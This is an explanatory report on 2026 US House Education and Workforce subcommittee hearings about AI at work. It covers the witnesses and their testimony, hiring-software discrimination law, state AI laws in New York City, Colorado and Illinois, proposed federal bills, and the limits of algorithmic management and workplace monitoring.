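# House Education and Workforce Committee Hearings on AI in the Workplace and Worker Protections

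## What hearings has the committee held on AI at work, and who testified?

In 2026, two subcommittees of the US House Committee on Education and Workforce held a series of hearings on artificial intelligence at work. Lawyers, economists, executives and worker advocates testified about how employers use software to screen job applicants, monitor and schedule staff, set pay and prevent injuries. The witnesses disagreed mainly about whether the country's main employment laws, which Congress wrote between 1935 and 1990, already cover the harms AI can do to workers or whether Congress should add rules specific to AI.

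### The committee and its powers

Republicans hold the majority in the current House, so one of their members, Tim Walberg of Michigan, chairs the committee. Robert C. "Bobby" Scott of Virginia is the ranking member, the senior member of the minority. The committee's membership page, *Full Committee*, lists 21 Republicans, 16 Democrats and four subcommittees, two of which deal with schools, colleges and training.

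The other two subcommittees divide up labor policy. The Subcommittee on Health, Employment, Labor, and Pensions (HELP, not to be confused with the Senate committee with the same initials) handles unions, employer-employee relations, and workplace benefits. Rick Allen of Georgia chairs it, and Mark DeSaulnier of California is its ranking member. The Workforce Protections subcommittee handles workplace safety and wage and hour law. Ryan Mackenzie of Pennsylvania chairs it, and Ilhan Omar of Minnesota is its ranking member. A single use of AI can fall under both subcommittees. For example, a camera in a delivery van is a safety device, which is a matter for Workforce Protections, but if it discourages drivers from talking about a union, it is also a labor relations problem for HELP.

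Witnesses at a hearing submit written testimony, summarize it aloud and answer members' questions. Their evidence can shape a bill or warn an agency or industry, but the hearing itself doesn't change the law or bind employers. Members amend and vote on bills at a separate meeting, called a markup, and a bill approved there must still pass both chambers and go to the president. The calendar in POPVOX's *Committee on Education and Workforce* runs from January 2025 to 12 June 2026 and names dozens of bills that the committee took to markup, but none of their names mentions AI.

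### The hearings and their witnesses

The table lists the five relevant workplace hearings. The witness lists for the Workforce Protections subcommittee come from notices by the minority, the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats: *Building an AI-Ready America* (2026) for 11 February, a second notice with the same title for 15 April, *Building a Safer Future* (2026) for 13 May and *On Call for America* (2026) for 9 June.

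| Date (2026) | Title | Subcommittee, chair and ranking member | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Building an AI-Ready America: Adopting AI at Work | HELP; Allen, DeSaulnier | Bradford Kelley (Littler Mendelson), David Walton (Fisher Phillips), Revana Sharfuddin (Mercatus Center), Tanya Goldman (Workshop) |
| 11 February | Building an AI-Ready America: Safer Workplaces Through Smarter Technology | Workforce Protections; Mackenzie, Omar | Johan Land (Samsara), Eric Hoplin (National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors), Jeffrey Buczkiewicz (Mason Contractors Association of America), Doug Parker (National Employment Law Project) |
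| 15 April | Building an AI-Ready America: Understanding AI's Economic Impact on Workers and Employers | Workforce Protections; Mackenzie, Omar | Rachel Greszler (Advancing American Freedom), Matthew Gizzo (Ogletree Deakins), Chatrane Birbal (CHRO Association), Sara Steffens (We Build Progress) |
| 13 May | Building a Safer Future: Private-Sector Strategies for Emerging Safety Issues | Workforce Protections; Mackenzie, Omar | Lorraine Martin (National Safety Council), Mellissa Peters (Ogletree Deakins), Pat Sughrue (Cianbro, for Associated Builders and Contractors), Doug Parker (Harvard Law School Center for Labor and a Just Economy) |
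| 9 June | On Call for America: Strengthening Access Through Locum Tenens Providers | Workforce Protections; Mackenzie, Omar | Jonathon Wolfson (Institute for the American Worker), Autumn Begay (CHG Healthcare), Liya Palagashvili (Mercatus Center), Katie Wells (AI Now Institute) |

House rules let the minority demand a day of witnesses it chooses. In practice, the two sides usually agree on a single panel, for which the majority's staff choose most of the witnesses and the ranking member chooses one. The usual ratio is said to be three to one, and all five panels fit it. The apparent minority witness is listed last in each row.

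This is an inference from the witnesses' affiliations, since the witness lists don't record who invited whom. Some cases are easy. Littler Mendelson, Fisher Phillips and Ogletree Deakins are law firms that represent employers, the CHRO Association represents the human resources chiefs of large companies, and Parker ran the Occupational Safety and Health Administration under President Biden. For the 13 May hearing, *Biden's OSHA chief tells GOP*, an article in the left-wing newspaper People's World, also supports the inference by putting Sughrue at the head of the "Republican witnesses".

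The House Education and Workforce Committee's May 2025 hearing on workplace safety had a similar panel. The printed record lists two company executives speaking for trade associations, a Littler Mendelson lawyer and one former OSHA official, Jordan Barab. A ratio of three majority witnesses to one minority witness therefore seems right. The number of witnesses who took a given view reflects which party controls the committee and isn't evidence that the view is correct. The majority doesn't always give its three seats to people who speak for employers. Sharfuddin is a labor economist who focused on the poor quality of federal data, and Martin runs a safety nonprofit.

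The three hearings in February and April were part of a longer series, "Building an AI-Ready America", which the full committee opened on 14 January. Witnesses that day included OpenAI's Chaya Nayak and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, according to *House Holds Hearing on Building an AI-Ready America* (2026) from ACTE, a career and technical education association. Other subcommittees then held hearings on teaching on 24 February, employer-led training on 4 March and higher education on 3 June. Rep. Burgess Owens' *Rep. Owens Holds Hearing on Higher Education in the Age of AI* (2026) counts the 3 June hearing as the seventh in the series, which is correct only if the 13 May hearing is excluded. The 9 June hearing came after that count, and its title doesn't include the series name either.

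Bloomberg Government's *AI Adds New Element to the Work-Safety Debate on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the 13 May hearing brought AI into a long-running debate over how far the government should regulate safety. At the 9 June hearing on locum tenens providers, clinicians who fill temporary gaps at hospitals and practices, Wells described apps that assign nurses to shifts and set their pay by algorithm (*On Call for America*, 2026).

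The series continued with a field hearing in Augusta, Georgia, on 24 July. The minority's notice lists a biotechnology executive, a farmer, a professor of AI and health, and Tony Barlow, a vice president of a Communications Workers of America local. The panel again appears to have been split three to one.

Neither party's autumn announcements mention a further hearing on AI. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Press Releases* for 7 October to 23 November list none. The committee majority's news page advertised sessions on school choice and sports gambling, and a field hearing in Charlotte on 13 November titled "Workers in Charge: Restoring Choice and Accountability in the Workplace".

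### The laws in dispute

Witnesses kept returning to five statutes.

- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it.
- The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bars discrimination against qualified people with disabilities and requires reasonable accommodation. The EEOC enforces its employment provisions.
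- The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects the right of most private-sector employees to organize, bargain and act together over working conditions, known as Section 7 rights. The National Labor Relations Board enforces it.
- The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 sets the minimum wage, overtime pay and limits on child labor. The Wage and Hour Division of the Labor Department enforces it.
- The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also in the Labor Department, enforces it.

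None of these laws was written with AI in mind, and both sides build their arguments on that fact. Kelley argued that the statutes forbid conduct regardless of the tool an employer uses, so a new tool doesn't require a new statute. Goldman replied, in effect, that workers often can't see how the software produces its decisions, which makes their legal rights hard to use. These laws also mostly protect employees, so most of them don't cover independent contractors, whatever software assigns the work. That limit is particularly relevant to the testimony on wages and gig work.

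### Where the leaders started

In January, Chairman Tim Walberg warned against a "rush into sweeping new rules and regulations" on AI and asked for clearer legal standards for independent work (Walberg, 2026, *Opening Statement of Rep. Tim Walberg*). He said labor law has fallen behind how people work and makes it hard for businesses to offer flexibility and benefits. He put the number of self-employed independent contractors at more than 70 million, but figures like his generally include anyone who did some freelance work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 11.9 million people in July 2023 whose main job was independent contracting. Walberg wanted changes to employment law that would make contracting easier, but was wary of changes aimed at AI.

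Allen's opening statement at the 3 February hearing was milder. SHRM, the professional association for human resources managers, quotes him telling employers that they build trust when they "communicate openly about how AI is deployed". DeSaulnier spoke next and began by telling Allen, "I could have written that opening statement by you myself".

DeSaulnier (2026) said in *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Mark DeSaulnier* that some employers had used AI to retaliate against workers trying to unionize and to hold down wages. He described software that tracks bathroom breaks and uses facial recognition to judge whether someone is paying attention to a screen, and he argued that AI makes discrimination harder to prove. He wanted workers and their representatives to be involved in developing and introducing the technology, and he wanted local, state and federal governments to provide safeguards.

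Allen and DeSaulnier largely agreed on the value of openness, but Allen presented disclosure as something good employers do, while DeSaulnier wanted government to guarantee protections whether or not the employer is a good one. Lokmat Times' *US Congress presses for stricter AI workplace rules* (2026) carried a news agency's account under a headline that fits DeSaulnier's position much better than Allen's. Allen was more plainly cautious in Augusta, where he warned against a one-size-fits-all approach and "unnecessary regulations that could stifle innovation" (*Opening Statement of Rep. Rick Allen*, 2026).

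Mackenzie made a similar argument at the April hearing. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Ryan Mackenzie*, Mackenzie (2026) added that Congress needed better information on how AI affects employees and employers before it legislated. He also pointed to laws in New York, California and Colorado and to the worry that they would leave companies facing conflicting requirements. These two points conflict slightly, because states can keep legislating while Congress waits for better data.

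### How many employers use AI

In *Building an AI-Ready America*, Sharfuddin (2026) gave the committee figures on AI use from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to firms every two weeks. In three rounds between 3 November and 14 December 2025, about 17 to 18 percent of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and roughly one in five expected to be using it within six months.

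Those figures shouldn't be compared with earlier ones from the same survey, because the question changed. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about AI used "in any of its business functions". A restaurant chain that cooked without AI but used it to sort job applications could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The change made the reported rate jump, and the bureau started a new series. The new wording is much better for the subjects of these hearings, since hiring, scheduling and monitoring are business functions but rarely part of what a company sells.

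The sector figures in Sharfuddin's testimony look wrong, or at least mismatched with the national rate. She reports that in late November 2025 adoption was highest in the information sector, at 14 to 18 percent, followed by professional services at 9 to 13 percent, with single digits in industries such as transportation. The national rate can't be 17 to 18 percent if only the leading sector reaches that level and the others are well below it. The sector figures may still follow the old wording, but the national figure is safer to use in any case.

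The share of firms using AI also understates the share of workers whose employers use it, because large firms adopt sooner. Sharfuddin cites research on an older Census survey which found that fewer than 6 percent of firms used AI-related technologies in 2018, but those firms employed just over 18 percent of workers. In April, Mackenzie called small businesses the "fastest adopters". That could be true of recent growth, since Sharfuddin says the gap between smaller and large firms was narrowing. But by Sharfuddin's account smaller firms were still behind in mid-2025, when under 9 percent of them used AI, compared with low double digits for large firms.

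AI use has since risen to a quarter of US businesses, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). But neither that figure nor the one from 2025 shows how many employers use AI to manage their own workers. Both include firms that only draft advertisements with a chatbot as well as firms that fire people on an algorithm's recommendation.

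### The requests for better data

Sharfuddin wanted to close that gap, and made three proposals.

1. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would try out a short set of AI questions in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. It would ask workers whether they use AI, for which tasks, and whether it has removed or added parts of their job.
2. The Census Bureau would make AI questions a permanent part of its business surveys and link the answers to its records of hiring, separations and wages. Researchers could then see what happens to workers at firms that adopt AI.
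3. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish a joint report every year.

The second proposal seems the most useful for settling arguments about pay and jobs, since it would link AI adoption to outcomes at each firm. None of the three would help much in disputes about hiring bias or surveillance, because workers can't report on a screening tool that rejected them without their knowledge, and payroll records don't show whether an employer monitored workers with cameras.

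At the 15 April hearing, witnesses again called for more federal data on how AI affects jobs and tasks, according to Citizen Portal's *Witnesses press Congress to expand Census and BLS data* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing.

The nearest thing to a result is a Senate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in December 2025, before Sharfuddin testified. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, backs it. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the bill would add questions to federal surveys about how people use AI at work and which occupations it affects most, set up a research hub in the Labor Department, and make employers disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The disclosure requirement goes further than any of Sharfuddin's proposals. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 29 July,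 the two senators were still asking colleagues for support. Palagashvili, who had testified in the House seven weeks earlier, asked at the same hearing for business surveys linked to hiring and wage outcomes, which is almost exactly Sharfuddin's second proposal.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The majority in the new House will choose the committee's chairs, its subjects and most of its witnesses. On 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, Scott wrote to the heads of ten federal departments and agencies to remind them of their duty to preserve records. He seems to be preparing to run the committee's investigations, though his letter isn't evidence of which party will have the votes. If Democrats do organize the House in January, the three-to-one witness ratio would probably reverse,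 with mostly worker advocates and one employers' lawyer testifying.

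## Do existing laws already deal with discrimination by hiring software?

Existing law forbids most of the discrimination that hiring software could cause, and neither side at the 3 February hearing disputed that. The two sides disagreed about whether rejected applicants, or an agency acting for them, can find out what happened and prove it.

### How the software screens applicants

An automated hiring tool can act at several points between an application and a job offer. Walton (2026) described three of these points to the HELP subcommittee in *Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace*.

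1. Software reads thousands of resumes in minutes, compares each applicant's education, experience and skills with the job's requirements, and produces a ranked list. Some tools also predict how well each candidate would do in the job.
2. A chatbot or virtual agent conducts a first interview. It asks standard questions and scores the answers for qualities such as communication skills and emotional intelligence.
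3. Other software checks backgrounds by searching databases for criminal records, past jobs and qualifications. Some services also look through public social media posts.

Walton said that, for certain jobs, some major employers have cut the time from application to offer to less than ten minutes. A person can't be doing much of the evaluating that quickly.

A mistake at one step carries over to the next, since an applicant ranked near the bottom may never reach the interview. The scores can also be wrong for reasons other than bias. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored six out of nine for English competency.

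### The case that current law is enough

Kelley (2026), in *Written Testimony*, saw "no regulatory vacuum" for new AI rules to fill. He held senior posts at the EEOC and the Labor Department before he joined Littler Mendelson. His hiring examples all concerned disability:

- A video interview tool gives lower scores to candidates who don't maintain eye contact, which could penalize people with impaired vision or autism.
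- A filter rejects applicants who report that they can't stand for 30 minutes and gives them no chance to ask for an accommodation.
- An algorithm detects a hand tremor and flags the applicant. A tremor can be a sign of Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy, so this could amount to a medical inquiry that the Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits.

Kelley seems to read the law correctly in all three cases, but the cases favor his argument. Besides requiring accommodation, the disabilities act restricts medical questions before a job offer and bans selection criteria that screen out disabled people unless the criteria are relevant to the job. Applicants can rely on those rules without statistics on how a whole group fared, but they usually need such statistics to show that a ranking is biased by race or sex.

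The examples also differ in how easily applicants can tell what counted against them. Someone who answers "no" to the standing question and is instantly rejected can guess the reason, but someone whom the software marks down for eye contact or a tremor will probably never learn that it measured either.

Kelley also warned that heavy regulation would push employers back toward subjective human judgment, which he called the source of many discrimination concerns. That's a fair point, because a biased tool could still discriminate less than the recruiter it replaced. But he gave no figures comparing the two.

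### Bias without intent

Goldman (2026), in *Testimony of Tanya L. Goldman*, accepted that current laws give workers "baseline protections", but she objected first to how developers build the tools. A model that learns from biased records will reproduce the bias, and she gave the example of software that predicts high performance for candidates who are named Jared or played lacrosse in high school. She was also concerned about tools that judge candidates' facial expressions or tone of voice, which may work less well for women, workers of color and people with disabilities. Her examples illustrate possible problems but don't show how often they occur.

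Disparate impact is important here because hiring software can produce a discriminatory result without anyone intending it. Suppose an employer trains a resume ranker on the records of its best-rated staff, and the software learns to favor people with no gaps in their work history. Of the 200 men and 100 women who apply, it selects 60 men and 18 women for interviews.

- The men's selection rate is 60/200, or 30 percent.
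- The women's selection rate is 18/100, or 18 percent.
- The ratio of the two rates is 18/30, or 0.6.

Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination. If the women sue and show that the software caused the gap, the employer must prove that favoring unbroken work histories is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even then, the women can win by showing that the employer refused an equally good method that would have excluded fewer of them.

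Without disparate impact liability, the women would have to prove that the employer treated them worse because of their sex. The software has no motives, and the manager who bought it may never have thought about gaps in work histories. The 0.6 ratio alone would rarely be enough to prove this kind of discrimination.

### The EEOC's change of course

Goldman testified that the EEOC had dismissed every complaint based on disparate impact, abandoning half a century of enforcement. The change followed an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC can't abolish the disparate-impact rule, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue. But they lose the help of an investigator with the power to demand an employer's records. This matters especially for hiring software, because applicants rarely see their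 own scores, let alone the selection rates for men and women.

The EEOC launched an initiative on AI in hiring in 2021. Kelley said it had been largely inactive in recent years and had issued no new guidance, which in his view "strongly suggests" that the agency found no AI risks that existing law does not cover.

The timing fits Goldman's explanation much better. Under President Biden, the EEOC published guidance on AI selection procedures and, in 2022, on software and disability discrimination. Goldman said the current administration then removed guidance and stopped enforcement. For most of 2025, the commission also lacked the quorum it needs for major decisions. The agency has changed leaders and stopped pursuing the most relevant type of case, so its silence doesn't show that the law works.

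Kelley's inference also conflicts with his own recommendations. He wanted agencies to issue guidance on how existing laws apply to AI, as the EEOC had done in its earlier documents. When other agencies acted, with a labor board memo on monitoring and a Labor Department bulletin on wages, he criticized them for overreach, though his complaints were specific. But if he counts it as overreach when an agency acts, and as a sign that the law is sufficient when it doesn't, it's hard to see what an agency could do that would count against his view.

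Goldman also called the enforcement agencies "chronically underfunded and understaffed", but gave no figures. More money would help with a backlog, but it would do little for the women in the example above if the EEOC still refused disparate impact cases.

### Hiring software in court

In 2023 the EEOC settled a lawsuit against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The settlement didn't set a legal precedent, so *Pramana* (2026), a technical paper on verifying the claims of AI agents, goes too far in treating the case as having established that existing laws cover AI hiring tools.

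It was also an unusually easy case. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's hiring law, points out that the software automatically screened out older applicants, which isn't a typical disparate impact problem. One applicant exposed the rule by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. That test is much less likely to work on software that weighs hundreds of details at once.

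The lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to process applications, is a harder test of existing law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications through its system. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide.

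These rulings support Kelley better than the EEOC's silence does, because they applied statutes from the 1960s to a software vendor that wasn't the employer. But they decided only whom applicants could sue and on what theory, not whether the software discriminates. The case survived because of disparate impact, the theory the EEOC has stopped pursuing.

Goldman's notes cite a newer case, in which applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring software company, in January 2026. The applicants argue that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which would give them a right to see the scores and dispute errors. If they win, an existing law would provide some of the openness that Goldman wants from a new one. The act would help less with tools that employers build and run themselves, because it mainly covers reports from outside companies.

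### What employers do voluntarily

Walton told the subcommittee that well-run companies already control these risks. Some regularly audit their tools for bias by race, sex and age, then adjust the algorithm, fix the training data or add human oversight. One major company, which he didn't name, found that its hiring AI favored men and scrapped it. Many require a person to review the software's recommendation before they hire, fire or promote anyone. Careful companies ask vendors what data they trained the tool on and how they test it, and write guarantees into the contract.

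He concluded that self-regulation "outperforms blanket restrictions", but he didn't compare companies under the two systems or say what share of employers take these precautions. "Some" and "many" could describe a small minority. Human review also has a weakness when the software ranks people, because a recruiter can carefully read its top 20 recommendations out of 1,000 resumes without looking at anyone it rejected.

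Goldman wanted the law to require disclosure, human oversight, and testing for bias before and during use. She and Walton mostly agree that a careful employer does these things. A mandate would matter for careless employers, whom Walton's evidence doesn't cover.

### New York City's disclosure law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring or promotion tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law sets no limit on how unequal the results can be. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

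Kelley said a Cornell University study had found that the vast majority of the city's employers weren't complying. Of 391 employers, 18 had published audit reports and 13 had posted notices. He reported the numbers correctly, but the study, *Null Compliance*, rejects his conclusion. It says a missing report can't count as noncompliance, a problem it calls "null compliance," because an employer might not use hiring software or might have decided that its software falls outside the law.

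The details of the study give more reasons for caution. In the fall of 2023, 155 students searched for the documents as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Only 267 of the employers had job openings in the city at the time, and those employers accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send after someone applies. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

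Employers can easily say the city's law doesn't cover them because coverage depends on how they use a tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use the same product and only one may need an audit. Kelley said employers can opt out if a human is involved in the decision. That overstates the exemption, since the law still covers a tool that outweighs every other factor, even when a person makes the final choice. In practice, though, employers decide for themselves whether their use is covered.

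Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue under federal law, and the city offers no protection in return. Existing discrimination law may therefore have discouraged employers from publishing audits that would make it easier to enforce.

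Better evidence of violations came from the New York State Comptroller in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors checked the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. The city's hotline also misrouted 75 percent of the state auditors' test calls.

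That last result undermines another of Kelley's points, that the city hadn't received a single complaint. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, says the state auditors counted two complaints in two years. Neither number is a good measure of how many job seekers had grievances if most callers never reached the right office. The agency has since agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

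Kelley called the law a cautionary tale, and it has achieved little. But SHRM, whose coverage he cited, quoted the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who called the law "absolutely toothless" and blamed the wide discretion it gives employers. Her criticism supports passing a stricter law at least as much as it supports having no law.

### Colorado and Illinois

Colorado's more ambitious AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination in hiring, lending, housing and other important decisions. Kelley told the subcommittee that the governor expressed "reservations" on the day he signed it, and that state leaders soon promised businesses a revision. Kelley was largely right in predicting confusion.

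The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court, which temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May. Kelley had criticized the original act's passage as rushed. The replacement also moved quickly, taking two weeks, but a bipartisan committee had recommended the changes (Goodwin, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*).

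The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It keeps many of the provisions that help applicants find out what happened. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Employers must give notice when they use a covered tool.
- Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they must explain the tool's role in plain language.
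- Applicants can ask for their data, correct factual errors and request human review.
- Employers and developers must keep compliance records for at least three years.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The law supplements the statutes Kelley relies on. It creates no new right for individuals to sue, but it establishes how courts should divide fault between developers and employers when applicants sue under existing discrimination law.

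Neither version had been in operation by early December 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that final rules would arrive only shortly before that date, and asked for at least 12 more months. The attorney general's office kept the date in its October draft but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

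California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's but cover different tools. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that Colorado covers tools that guide or assist a decision if they have more than a trivial influence on it. California covers them only when no person with the knowledge and authority to change the result reviews it. A resume ranker could therefore be covered in Colorado but not in California if a recruiter with that knowledge and authority reviews its rankings. Employers complain about this kind of variation between state laws.

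Illinois took a simpler approach and added AI to its existing Human Rights Act. Goldman said it is now a civil rights violation there to use AI in employment decisions without notifying workers or applicants, or in ways that cause unlawful discrimination. According to AI Law Tracker, the change took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Preemption or a federal floor

Kelley wanted Congress to adopt a national standard that "expressly preempts conflicting state and local frameworks". He said small companies in particular lack the resources to follow many different rules. Goldman wanted any federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further.

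Kelley's proposal for a national standard fits awkwardly with the rest of his testimony. If existing law is sufficient and Congress shouldn't write AI-specific workplace rules, the standard would mostly remove state protections without replacing them. It would also depart from the model he was defending, because Title VII sets a minimum and leaves states free to ban more kinds of discrimination. His argument about compliance costs is stronger, but a detailed federal minimum could also reduce those costs if enough states chose to adopt it.

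Congress has so far refused to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, but it can add to the pressure on legislators. Goodwin lists the administration's campaign among the concerns that led Colorado to reconsider.

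*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July on another federal proposal against state AI laws. The proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the Colorado and California rules to take effect on 1 January, so preemption of those laws remains a proposal.

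### Two bills in Congress

Goldman pointed the subcommittee to several bills, two of which deal directly with hiring.

The No Robot Bosses Act (H.R. 6371) would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system for decisions such as hiring and firing. Employers would have to test the system for bias before using it and regularly afterward, have a trained person oversee its output, and explain its use to applicants and workers.

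The AI Civil Rights Act (S. 3308 and H.R. 6356) also covers areas such as housing, credit and health care. It would ban algorithms that cause an unjustified disparate impact, require independent evaluations of risky systems, and let individuals sue both developers and the companies that use their products.

Members introduced both bills in late 2025. Neither has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends. After the February hearing, the CHRO Association thought members of both parties were still wary of overregulating AI, although several Democrats and a growing number of Republicans wanted more safeguards for workers.

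The AI Civil Rights Act seems better suited to closing the gap in enforcement, because applicants could enforce it themselves without waiting for an agency to act, and the evaluations it requires could give them evidence. Under the No Robot Bosses Act, more applicants would learn that software had assessed them. But its human oversight rule would do little for the women in the earlier example if the recruiter reviewed only the candidates the software had selected.

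## What limits should there be on software that monitors, manages and pays workers?

Employers usually use a hiring tool on a person once, but management software can affect every shift that person works afterward. The limit with the broadest support among the witnesses was that employers should tell workers what they record and how they use it. As with hiring tools, the witnesses disagreed about whether Congress should require this disclosure.

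### From data to decisions

Algorithmic management starts with data about workers. *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (Abruzzo, 2022) describes warehouses that track staff with wearable devices, cameras and radio-frequency badges, employers that follow drivers by GPS, and office software that logs keystrokes and takes screenshots or webcam photos. *Testimony of Sara Steffens* gives a newer example from April. Burger King is testing a headset with a chatbot called Patty in 500 US restaurants. The chatbot listens to staff serving customers and rates their friendliness, apparently by whether they use certain words.

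Software then compares the data with a target, a forecast or a rule, and produces one of several results:

- **A schedule.** The software assigns shifts or tasks. Walton warned that such a system could schedule excessive overtime, so a manager must be able to step in quickly.
- **A score.** It rates workers on measures such as output and completed goals. Some companies show employees their scores and explain the calculation.
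- **A warning.** A low score or a long pause can lead to discipline. Goldman gave the example of a pregnant worker who has permission to take extra bathroom breaks but misses a productivity standard that ignores them.
- **A pay offer.** An app shows a worker a shift and a price, which may differ from the price it shows someone else.

The same methods can help workers. Walton cited Nebraska Medicine, a hospital system that used software to spot signs of burnout, such as several hard shifts in a row, and prompt managers to check on the nurse. Turnover among first-year nurses fell by nearly half within eight months, compared with the year before, though other changes may explain part of the drop.

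In principle, a worker could challenge the data, the target or the manager's decision to act on the result. But she first has to know that software was involved. Even then, an inaccurate score isn't illegal in itself. Most American employees work at will, so their employer can fire them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A worker who can prove the error may still have no legal claim unless it led to discrimination, unpaid wages or another violation. A union contract can give her a way to appeal.

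### How common it is

Goldman told the HELP subcommittee that 90 percent of US employers in a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, used algorithmic management. She reported the figure correctly, but it doesn't measure AI use. The survey, reported in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), covered more than 6,000 firms in six countries. A firm counted as a user if its manager reported at least one of 15 kinds of tool, including software that allocates schedules or records working time. The OECD says these tools don't necessarily use AI and attributes the high rates to its broad definition.

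Even so, most of the American firms were doing much more than keeping electronic timesheets. Over three-quarters of US managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools. Only eight of the 15 are for instructing or evaluating workers, so each of those firms must have had at least two for monitoring them.

The managers' doubts support Goldman's argument better than the 90 percent figure does. Across the six countries, 28 percent of managers who used the tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 percent said they couldn't follow the software's logic. The United States had the largest share of managers with concerns.

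### The labor board's memo on monitoring

The general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board is its chief prosecutor and uses memos to tell regional offices which cases to pursue. Jennifer Abruzzo, who held the post under President Biden, issued the memo on monitoring, GC 23-02, on 31 October 2022.

Part of it restated existing law. In 2018 the board had found that an employer broke the law by reviewing break-room camera footage to watch workers hand out union literature. In 2019 it said the same of deliberately monitoring union supporters' Facebook posts. Abruzzo also proposed a new test:

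1. If an employer's monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from organizing or other protected activity, the board would presume that they were illegal.
2. The employer could respond that it had a legitimate need and no less harmful way to meet it.
3. The board would weigh that need against the workers' rights.
4. An employer that won would still have to tell workers what technology it used, why, and what it did with the information, unless special circumstances justified secrecy.

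This test differs from Walton's view of the law mainly in giving more weight to effect than to purpose. Suppose a warehouse tracks all of its workers' pauses to meet delivery targets, and its managers never think about unions. Walton would call the tracking lawful because its purpose is productivity. Under Abruzzo's test, the tracking would be presumed illegal if it left workers no real chance to talk to each other.

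Kelley objected that the test left key terms undefined, implied that most monitoring was illegal and gave little weight to employers' reasons. He added that it could force employers to choose between labor law and the safety and discrimination laws that require them to watch for hazards and harassment. His complaint about vagueness is the strongest, because an employer can't easily predict when its cameras, badges and quotas would together deter a reasonable worker. His other objections are weaker, because the second and third steps consider the employer's reasons, and monitoring that another law requires should be among the easiest to justify.

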